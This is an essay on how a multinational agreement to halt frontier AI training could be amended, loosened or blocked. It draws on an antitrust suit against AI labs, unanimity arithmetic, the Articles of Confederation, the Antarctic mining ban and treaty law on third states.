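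Amodei foresaw the legal problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and he warned that some of this coordination would need government support. He wanted the government to mediate the discussions or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

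On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

As Levine (2026) explains in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the plaintiffs argue that a subscription buys ongoing improvements as well as access to today's models, so a customer who pays the same price for slower improvement has paid too much. They do not allege that prices rose. They seek triple damages and an injunction. They concede that no effect has yet appeared in the products, because development takes months.

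The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They also cite a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private agreements.

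By 3 October the four companies had received the complaint but had not responded, and the court had not certified a class. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

The companies have reasonable answers. An executive can endorse a proposal without agreeing to carry it out, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar conduct by rivals. Altman's remark about not waiting appears to concern showing that OpenAI's models are safe, and each company can take the first step in Amodei's plan, admitting outside evaluators, without its rivals. Companies may also lawfully ask the government for regulation, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google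 violated antitrust laws* (2026). Lehane's statement is harder to explain as opinion, but several weeks of joint work on safety testing need not include any agreement about pace.

Critics also question the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies (Fortune 2026). A rule that restrained only the largest developers would be a poor way to keep small ones out, but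 it could still help the leader if it stopped the nearest rivals from catching up.

The scope of the exemption also matters, because a waiver for conversations, which is what Amodei requested, would not by itself authorise a joint limit on development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request to Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but the plaintiffs in *Buist* say that Congress has not enacted any.

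Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead warns that the fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing law leaves more room than the debate over an exemption suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies instead. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan.

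One of those experts doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI company that defended a slowdown by arguing that competition itself is dangerous would face the same objection.

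*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offers a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Government supervision could make such talks safer for customers, because an official in the room could let engineers compare test results but stop the conversation if it turned to prices or release dates. The official would be less useful if the government also wanted its national champions to face fewer competitors.

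By November, Amodei had turned to legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a federal law with speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wrote that obeying such a law should not protect companies from liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). If Congress set the pace, the companies could follow it without having to agree among themselves.

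Antitrust law would be a poor safeguard against the reopening in the table, even if the *Buist* plaintiffs won. It treats an agreement to slow down as suspect but gives little ground for challenging rivals that end one, because ending it restores competition. Antitrust law would be more useful against a rule that kept newcomers out.

### Publication and delay

A halt agreement could require the parties to publish any loosening of its terms and wait, say, a year before it takes effect. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time, because waiting alone postpones the gain and the danger equally and so does not change the parties' decision.

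Researchers could use it to test for the danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that reopening would cause the disaster, and a year of independent testing would detect the danger 80 percent of the time when it is real, with no false alarms. The parties would then keep the halt in 8 percent of cases, and the chance of disaster would fall to 2 percent. Each party would expect to gain 1.84 and lose 0.2, for a net gain of 1.64 instead of 1. The world would gain 1.68 instead of losing 6. Outsiders would still lose 1.6, but the parties should welcome the test unless they are very impatient.

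Other governments and voters could use the year to arrange ways to penalize the parties for the change. In the example, sanctions or lost elections that reduce each party's payoff by more than 1 would be enough to stop it. This protects people who can punish a government or a company, but does little for poor countries or future generations.

A public waiting period also gives the parties a year to stockpile chips for a known reopening date, so any limit on chip production should stay in force until the waiting period ends. Companies have another reason to dislike publication, because the plaintiffs in *Buist* are using open discussion as evidence of a conspiracy. A business review letter that covered the required disclosures would reduce that risk.

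### Consent from an outside body

A stronger remedy would be to require an outside body's approval for any loosening of the agreement. If that body counted everyone's losses, it would refuse the change in the table. AI executives have already proposed several regulators, though for other purposes. In Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei favours a federal agency that could block a model's release, Hassabis favours an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman favours an international forum led by the United States.

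Whether any of these would be an outsider depends on the agreement. A federal agency could represent the public in a pact among American companies, but in a treaty with China it would belong to one of the parties. A body that depends on the industry's fees may hesitate to refuse something the whole industry wants.

The parties could also abolish the body by the same joint consent that created it. Articles 36 and 37 of the Vienna Convention partly address this problem. They let a treaty give a right to a state that is not a party, and if the parties intended the right to be irrevocable, they cannot later revoke it without that state's consent. The United States and China could thus give Brazil or India an irrevocable right to veto any increase in the training limit. The two articles cover only states, so a scientific panel could not hold such a right.

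Enforcing the right against two great powers would be difficult. An outside state could hold one of three keys, all needed to unlock the chips, but the two parties could work together to replace the chips. A country with its own leverage would be harder to ignore, such as the Netherlands, home to ASML, the main supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But cutting off supplies would not stop the parties from using the chips they already had.

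### Terms closed to revision

The parties could instead declare some terms unamendable. Germany's constitution does this for human dignity and the basic principles of democracy, and the country's constitutional court can strike down amendments that violate them. Two powers could still agree to repeal an unamendable term, such as a permanent chip cap, but they would have to do it openly rather than present it as a routine adjustment.

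Procedural terms are better candidates for permanence than the training limit itself. The parties could permanently ban secret exemptions and prohibit loosening the limit without independent tests and a waiting period. Parties acting in good faith would lose little, and they could still change the limit when the evidence supported it.

National law could make these terms harder to escape. Congress could forbid the president to approve a higher limit without a congressional vote, just as it once refused to fund missile tests that relied on a looser reading of the ABM Treaty. China's legislature is unlikely to resist the country's leadership like this. But both countries must sign any loosening, so an effective obstacle in either would keep the limit in place for both.

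## When one party blocks a change the others need

Requiring every party's consent can prevent a reckless loosening of the limit, but it can also block a change that the halt badly needs. Suppose new research shows that models trained with 10^23 operations are dangerous, and nine of the ten parties want to lower the limit from 10^24. Under this unanimity rule, the tenth party can keep the old limit in force for everyone. A party that refuses a change the others want is called a holdout.

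### Sincere and strategic holdouts

A sincere holdout thinks the change is wrong. It may doubt the research, or expect the lower limit to harm its hospitals and companies more than the danger would. A strategic holdout has no strong objection but refuses because the others might offer something for its signature, perhaps chips or concessions in a trade dispute. Better evidence may persuade a sincere holdout but will not persuade a strategic one. The other parties may find it hard to tell which kind they face, because a strategic holdout gets more from them if its objections sound principled.

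A party with a veto can demand more as the others' need for a change grows. Suppose tightening the agreement is worth 4 to one party and costs the other 1. Any payment between 1 and 4 from the first party to the second would leave both better off. If a serious accident then makes the change worth 40 to the first party, the second can ask for almost 40, even though its own cost is still 1. If the accident frightens the second party as well, it also needs the change, and its refusal is a bluff. The bluff may still work if the first party is less willing to wait, and everyone stays exposed to the danger until they agree.

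In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock wrote that when a decision needs everyone's agreement, each voter's consent is "a monopoly of an essential resource", and each can try to capture the whole benefit. Several holdouts may together demand more than the total benefit. If a change would bring eight parties a total gain of 8, and two others each want 5 for signing, the eight would have to pay 10, which is more than they gain.

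Larger groups make this worse. In a two-party negotiation, a party that refuses to sign knows it gives up its own share of the gain. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, argues that each member of a larger group feels less responsible for a failure and is slower to make concessions.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

In a large group, honest disagreement is enough to block most good changes. Suppose each party independently accepts a good change with probability 0.95. The chance that all *n* parties accept is then 0.95^*n*, which is 90 percent for two parties, 60 percent for ten and 8 percent for fifty.

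Unanimity also blocks bad changes. If each party independently has a 0.3 probability of wrongly accepting a bad change, the change passes 9 percent of the time with two parties and 0.2 percent of the time with five. The table compares unanimity with a rule that lets a change pass despite one refusal.

| Parties | Good change, unanimity | Good change, one refusal allowed | Bad change, unanimity | Bad change, one refusal allowed |
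|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99.8% | 9% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 98% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% | 0.0006% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | Almost never | Almost never |

When every party must consent to a change, going from two parties to five blocks nearly all the bad changes, while going from five to ten mainly blocks good ones. An agreement among ten parties could therefore let changes pass despite one refusal, at little risk. With two parties, the same rule would let either one change the agreement alone, and bad changes would pass about half the time.

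Like the calculation for the asymmetric rule, these figures assume that the parties judge independently. Shared scientific advice makes their judgments less independent, as does the tendency of small states to follow a powerful ally. In the extreme case, all parties judge alike, so a misleading safety report convinces either all of them or none. Bad changes would then pass 30 percent of the time and good changes 95 percent, however many parties there are. Sharing sources of information therefore allows more good changes to pass under a unanimity rule, but also more bad ones.

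Rivalry can have the opposite effect. If the United States and China each distrust whatever the other favours, they may never make the same mistake, and the 9 percent chance of a bad change falls towards zero. Fewer good changes would pass too if each side also rejected sound proposals because of who made them. The probabilities also change once parties start bargaining, because a party that would have accepted a change may refuse when it sees another rewarded for refusing.

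### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

Buchanan and Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what the group will have to decide. In their account, the best rule minimises the sum of two costs. The external cost is the harm a member expects from decisions that others make against its wishes. It falls as more members must consent, and reaches zero under unanimity. The decision-making cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises steeply near unanimity, because the group can no longer turn to someone else when a member asks too much.

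Here is how that might look for a halt with ten parties. The numbers are illustrative.

| Consents required | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

In this example the parties should require nine consents, because requiring a tenth would spare each of them a loss of 2 but impose a loss of 11. Buchanan and Tullock give a real example: some American cities let a landowner depart from the zoning rules unless the owners of 20 percent of the nearby property object. A stubborn neighbour might hold out for the whole profit if unanimity were required, but under this rule he has reason to accept a reasonable offer, because too few others may join his protest.

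The best rule for approving a change depends on the change. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property or other basic rights, and to accept a lower threshold for ordinary public business. Loosening the agreement's limits in a way that might lead to human extinction surely calls for near-unanimity, while updating the list of controlled chips probably doesn't.

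Buchanan and Tullock were more pessimistic about groups whose members differ sharply. Such a group has difficulty reaching agreement, but its members fear each other too much to accept being outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that it should decide fewer things collectively. Washington and Beijing could follow this advice by requiring few joint decisions and settling as much as possible in the original agreement.

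Rae (1975) rejected the ideal of government by universal consent, arguing that people are inevitably vulnerable to the authority of others. This objection has force for a halt agreement because if nine parties need a lower limit and the tenth refuses, the nine must live with its decision, although nobody has outvoted them. Buchanan and Tullock can count this harm as a decision-making cost, since they include the value of bargains that are never made. But then the steep rise in decision-making costs near unanimity may matter far more than the time diplomats spend in meetings.

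### Thirteen states and one tax

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, gave Congress no power to tax, and any amendment needed the approval of all thirteen state legislatures. Maryland had already delayed the Articles themselves by refusing to ratify them until Virginia and New York agreed to give up claims to western land, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Articles of Confederation*.

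On 3 February 1781, Congress asked the states to let it collect a 5 percent duty on imports. Maryland ratified the Articles of Confederation less than a month later, which turned the request into an amendment that every state had to approve. By the autumn of 1782, all except Rhode Island had done so. Congress tried and failed to persuade Rhode Island, and in December Virginia withdrew its own approval. *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, gives this history. Rhode Island's refusal had delayed the amendment long enough for Virginia to change its mind. A halt agreement could prevent such withdrawals by making each approval binding for a fixed period.

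Congress tried again in April 1783 with a tax limited to 25 years. Once every state had agreed, revoking the arrangement would require the consent of all the states or of a majority in Congress, according to the text in CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). The proposal therefore replaced unilateral revision with joint revision, much as the argument for a revisable halt recommends, but it could not take effect until every state had joined.

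By 1786 only New York was still refusing acceptable terms, and its final refusal in February 1787 ended the attempt. Some of the resistance to the tax was sincere. Massachusetts had agreed only on condition that Congress respect rights such as trial by jury, and a writer defending New York's position warned that power in Congress's hands "might destroy our liberties" (CSAC's *The Incorporation of State-Guaranteed Rights unto the Confederation Government, 1783–1786* (2024)). But New York also had a financial reason to refuse, because it earned a good income from duties at its own port.

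The other states eventually bypassed the rule. The 1787 Philadelphia convention wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it. Johnson's *Impost Begat Convention* traces the terms of New York's 1788 ratification debate back to the quarrel over the 1783 tax. Parties to a deadlocked halt might also abandon the treaty and start again. That worked for the American states, but a halt could lose its force while negotiators drafted a replacement, and the party that had blocked the change might use the gap to race.

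### Consensus before talks can start

The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva with 65 member states, requires consensus even on its agenda. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, all the members must agree on what a committee may discuss before it can begin. The last treaty the Conference negotiated was the 1996 ban on nuclear test explosions. India blocked the finished text, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it, so each of them also has a veto.

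The Conference has produced no treaty since. In March 2022, its members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations, in a decision reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them in February 2024 that the deadlock was not acceptable (Global Issues' *Deadlock over disarmament 'not acceptable'* (2024)). Pakistan has been one of the main obstacles. It opposes a ban on producing new material for nuclear weapons that would leave India with a larger existing stock. A country in second place in AI might likewise object to a change that froze the existing distribution of chips.

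*Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* blames the Conference's deadlock on an extreme version of the consensus rule and on members who put national preferences ahead of compromise. It recommends moving the main issues to forums where no state has a veto. But many states think consensus gives an outcome legitimacy and universal reach, and they often seek it even where the rules allow a vote, according to the UN disarmament office's *What can be done to support meaningful and inclusive disarmament outcomes* (2026). A nuclear treaty may not achieve much, for example, if the nuclear powers have voted against it.

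The same problem came up in November 2026, when the 128 parties to a convention on inhumane weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on weapons that choose their targets without human control. More than 100 states wanted a new law, but after an all-night session the conference settled for a weaker mandate to work out "by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also attributes the outcome to Russia and reports that talks will continue until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States as an opponent too.

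Even if each of 128 independent parties were 99 percent likely to accept a good proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it is only 28 percent. A halt agreement with many members should at least let a minority put an item on the agenda and order a technical study. Members could keep their veto over the final decision but could not stop the others from examining the evidence.

### The Antarctic compromise

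The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, which bans mining in Antarctica indefinitely, combines joint revision with a limited right to leave. Until 2048, lifting the ban requires the agreement of all the Consultative Parties, the countries with a vote in governing the continent. From then on, any of them can call a review conference, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains.

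Article 25 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) lets any Consultative Party request a review conference from 2048. At that conference, a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that were Consultative Parties in 1991, can adopt an amendment. The amendment enters into force only once three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties, including all 26, have ratified it. Any amendment to the mining ban must also include a binding system for deciding whether and how mining may take place. If an amendment has not entered into force three years after its adoption, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later, so no party could leave by this route before 2053.

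The exit right resulted from a holdout by the United States. In June 1991, it refused to sign a draft that the other 25 voting countries were ready to accept (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*). A British minister told Parliament that the Americans wanted more time to consider how the parties could amend the ban (UK Parliament's *HC Deb 26 June 1991 vol 193 cc984-6* (1991)). Green Left's *U.S. targets last wilderness*, a hostile account, reports that the United States objected to giving every country a veto over mining and proposed that any country could leave on two years' notice. The final text kept the two-year notice period but allowed withdrawal only after an amendment had failed. On 3 July, President George H. W. Bush announced that this alternative met American concerns (George Bush Presidential Library (1991)).

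The exit clause changes what a holdout can expect if it refuses a change. Suppose eleven of the twelve parties to a halt adopt a higher training limit, which the twelfth must also ratify. The twelfth values the old limit at 3, the new one at 2.5 and a collapse of the halt at 1. If the others have no right to leave, it refuses and keeps the old limit. If they can leave, it expects refusal to end the halt, so it ratifies. An ordinary withdrawal clause would create the same pressure, but any single party could use it. Under the Antarctic rule, most of the parties must support a specific change before any party can leave over it.

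A halt agreement should copy this clause with care. The clause helps only when the blocked change would loosen the limits, because parties that want a lower limit gain nothing from being free to race. It would also do little in a treaty between two states, because neither can adopt an amendment without the other's vote. It might help there if a president agreed to a change and the Senate then refused to ratify it. But the protocol lets any party leave after an amendment fails, including the party that caused the failure. A government that wanted to escape could vote for an amendment, decline to ratify it and leave once it failed. Limiting the exit right to parties that had ratified the amendment would remove this loophole.

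### Consent under pressure

A party can also overcome a holdout by threatening it. In the two-party game, the second party gets 3 under the halt and 2 under an uneven loosening, so it refuses the change. If the first party threatens trade sanctions that would reduce the second party's payoff by 1.5, refusing would leave the second party with only 1.5, so it signs. The agreement still requires both signatures, but a party may now sign a change that leaves it worse off than under the original halt.

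Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. An amendment is itself a treaty, so the rule covers it too. If a country agreed to a higher limit because its rival threatened to bomb its data centres, the amendment would be void and the old limit would still apply. Some states wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well, but the conference that adopted the Convention instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A threat to cut off chip supplies therefore probably falls outside Article 52, although it may be the threat a party to an AI halt is most likely to face.

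American contract law lets a party cancel a modification if an improper threat left it no reasonable alternative. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003) argue in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* that this rule can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a seller has promised to deliver a machine for 100. The buyer values it at 150, and the seller's costs have unexpectedly risen to 130. Delivery would cost the seller 30, while breaking the contract would cost only 20 in damages, so the threat to break it is credible. At a new price of 120, the seller loses 10 instead of 20, and the buyer gains 30 instead of collecting 20. If courts refuse to enforce the new price, the seller has no reason to deliver, and both are worse off.

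By this reasoning, a party that really would abandon the halt should be able to get a concession that keeps it in. This is less convincing when the party can create the threat itself. A country could stockpile chips until its threat to race became believable, then demand a higher limit. Granting that demand would encourage the preparations that the halt most needs to prevent. Physical safeguards would help, because a threat to race isn't credible if the party is unable to race.

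Bargaining strength can also shift without anyone making a threat. Choi and Triantis (2026), in *Designing Contract Modification*, observe that firms often revise long-term contracts after one of them has gained better outside options. They see this as an advantage, because a firm that expects to grow stronger may refuse to commit now unless it knows it can ask for better terms later. China might likewise sign an early halt that set its share of computing power below America's if it expected to renegotiate once its chip industry caught up. The prospect of that renegotiation would make the United States less willing to sign.

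Choi and Triantis therefore want courts to be more willing to enforce such changes, and to require the parties to bargain in good faith so that neither can exploit investments the other has already made. No court could easily impose this duty on two great powers. But the parties could require every proposal to come with evidence about AI, and forbid anyone to tie consent to tariffs or territorial disputes. The parties would still threaten each other in private, but having to defend their positions in public would make those threats harder to disguise.

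### Finke's conditions for loosening

Parties could give holdouts less opportunity to block a change by agreeing in advance on what would justify it. Finke studies such "relaxation conditions", which raise a limit on training when met. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a halt, that weaker AI powers remain outside it, and that no signatory can physically switch off another's chips. None of the treaties Finke surveys specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end.

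Finke judges conditions by accuracy, preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, ranked in that order. Accuracy is how well a condition shows that the dangers have fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer. Preservation of sovereignty means leaving states a plausible way out if they change their minds. Verifiability is how easily the parties can tell that a condition has been met, and precedent is its success in earlier agreements.

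| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
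| Expiry on a set date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to define. A council of experts could decide when progress was enough, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council. Tests can also mislead. Finke cites a 2025 experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours without finding one method that got harmful answers from a model on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a later challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

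Some of the conditions for loosening the halt would let new holdouts block the change. If loosening required a particular country to join a global AI project, that country could block it by staying out. If it required a year without AI-related incidents, someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident.

Finke recommends postponing the choice. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties had not agreed on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also leave earlier after extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

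The plan gives negotiators time to learn, and the parties' right to reject the conditions guards against ones that are too lax or too strict. But it gives a large advantage to any party that wants to race. That party can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the halt expire, so the deadline works like any other sunset clause. In Finke's own table, a fixed time limit rates low on accuracy, the paper's most important criterion. Keeping the halt in force until the parties accepted a set of conditions would be safer, because a reckless party could not end it by refusing to negotiate. The drawback is that a cautious party could delay the benefits of AI for years.

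Finke also suggests that, if unanimity looks too unlikely, a designated subset of signatories could decide instead. NATO and China together have 33 governments. If each independently accepted a good set of conditions with probability 0.95, all 33 would accept only 18 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a group of five. The five would still block nearly all bad proposals if they judged independently. The United States and four close allies might effectively share one opinion, so the choice of members matters more than the number.

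### Getting past a holdout without weakening the halt

Exit rights and expiry dates put the most pressure on a holdout that wants to keep the halt, but they do so by making the halt less secure. Allowing a majority to loosen the limit has a similar drawback, because a party could be outvoted on a change that leaves it worse off than under the agreement it signed. Majority voting does less damage when it can only tighten the limit, as under the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, because an outvoted party may resent the new limit but the vote does not permit anyone to race.

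Changing the limit in smaller steps would keep the agreement binding. Buchanan and Tullock observed that people bargain hardest when a single decision is worth a great deal, and that a series of small exchanges leaves less to bargain over. Finke also envisages gradual increases. Instead of raising the training limit tenfold at once, the parties could double it several times, with a safety review before each increase. A holdout could demand less for each signature, and every party would keep the right to stop at the next step. This wouldn't help in an emergency, when the parties need to tighten the limit sharply and immediately.

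For emergencies, the parties could let tighter limits take effect at once and have a tribunal decide later whether anyone deserves compensation. A party could no longer exploit the others' fear by withholding its signature, because the limits would take effect without it. The tribunal would need to base any award on the party's actual losses rather than on how much the others would have paid to avoid delay. This method does not work for loosening limits, since no award could compensate people for a catastrophe.

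The parties could also agree in advance on what would trigger a lower limit, before they know which of them it would hurt. For example, the limit might fall by a factor of ten if independent laboratories showed that a model trained below it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The lower limit would take effect without further consent from any party. A party that doubted the result could ask other laboratories to repeat the test, but the lower limit would apply in the meantime.

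## People affected by the agreement who have no vote on changing it

A party to the agreement can refuse to sign a change it dislikes. If the United States and China ran a halt by themselves, no other government could do this. Most people in the two countries would also have little influence over the changes.

### Who is left out

Other governments would have good reason to fear that the agreement would be loosened. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" that would cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. The switch would shut down the models Barbados had bought, but an attacking agent could be running in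 another country.

Richer countries have a similar problem. Fortune (2026) summarises an argument by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment that most advanced economies depend on foreign defences against AI-powered threats, and on computing power that American and Chinese supply chains largely control. If the United States and China loosened the limit, these countries might face new methods of attack before anyone sold them a defence. If the halt lasted too long, they would stay dependent on the same suppliers.

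Smaller developers gain little from a higher limit that only their largest rivals can afford to use. But a long halt could leave them permanently behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by the middle of 2025. The MIRI draft would leave these models in use but ban training new ones with that many operations. A company that started late could not build an equivalent without better methods, and the draft also restricts research into those.

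Citizens of the participating countries could lose jobs or privacy if their governments loosened the halt for commercial or military reasons. Unlike Chinese citizens, Americans can vote out a government that does this, though they vote mostly on other issues. A long halt could also hurt people's savings, since roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For many people, delayed medical progress would matter more than any of these losses.

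About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would have prevented one in a hundred of those deaths, extending a halt by ten years would result in 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so by this rough calculation the extension saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would have prevented one death in ten, the threshold would be 0.75 points.

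These figures count only people alive today. Anyone who also counts future people would accept the extension for a much smaller reduction in risk, because extinction would keep all of them from being born. Future people would lose some benefits if a halt went on too long, but they could still end the halt.

### Two governments deciding for everyone

Under the MIRI draft, the two-member Executive Council could raise the training limit for every country without asking any other government. It would also appoint the head of the technical body and could dismiss them. Its members would pay the whole regular budget. Other governments could join the Council's deliberations and see sensitive information only if the Council invited them.

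The inspection rules are just as uneven. Any party may request a search of a suspected site, but the Council must approve it by consensus. The United States could block a search if Japan suspected a secret project in California, but Japan could not block a search if the United States and China suspected a secret project in Osaka. A Brazilian university would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train a model with more than 10^22 operations, while Brazil would have no inspector at American or Chinese sites.

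Countries would be worse off outside the agreement. The draft denies non-members any AI chips or factories that could lead to superintelligence, and it allows members to use force against a non-member that tries to build it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to join because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would then have the duties of a member without even the right to attend the review conference.

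Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because no halt could work without them. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused without restraining anyone else, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most governments to follow the two leaders, attracted by security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses, or pushed by sanctions. They also leave room for more Council members, such as states with particular leverage over AI development, but MIRI describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China.

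In reply to the charge that this concentrates power, they argue that without a halt, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it with little public oversight. They think it would be better for two governments to hold that power than ten executives. This is a strong argument for letting Washington and Beijing start a halt quickly, but a much weaker one for letting them end it by themselves, since a decision to resume development could come years later, when there would be time to consult others.

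Scher and colleagues also cite a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that superintelligence should wait for broad scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a long record of success in safety research but not public approval, and the draft has no procedure for finding out whether the public approves.

### What treaty law gives outsiders

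Articles 34 to 37 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (United Nations, 1980) cover states that are not parties to a treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for such a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on a duty only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. A treaty between the United States and China therefore could not oblige India to stop training large models without India's written acceptance.

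The two powers could still refuse to sell India chips, because refusing to trade imposes no treaty duty on India. They could not use the treaty to justify bombing an Indian data centre. Under the MIRI draft, the parties agree not to treat a measured attack of this kind as aggression, but that promise binds only them, so India would keep its ordinary rights under the UN Charter.

A treaty can give a third state rights more easily than duties, because Article 36 presumes that the state accepts a right unless it indicates otherwise. Under Article 37, the parties normally need the state's consent to change a duty it has accepted, but they can change or revoke a right without its consent unless they meant the right to be irrevocable. A treaty that promised third states a year's warning before the parties loosened its restrictions should therefore say plainly that the promise is permanent.

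A state can lose this protection by joining. If India joined the MIRI treaty as an ordinary member, it would no longer be a third state and would have agreed to a clause that lets the Council amend the treaty for everyone. If it disliked an amendment, it could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. A careful government would therefore insist on changes to the amendment clause before signing. Citizens, companies and future people have no comparable protection.

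### The Antarctic club

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty also gave a small group control over something that affects everyone. Its twelve founders have permanent votes as Consultative Parties. Any other member can gain a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica, for example by building a scientific station, which many poor countries could not afford.

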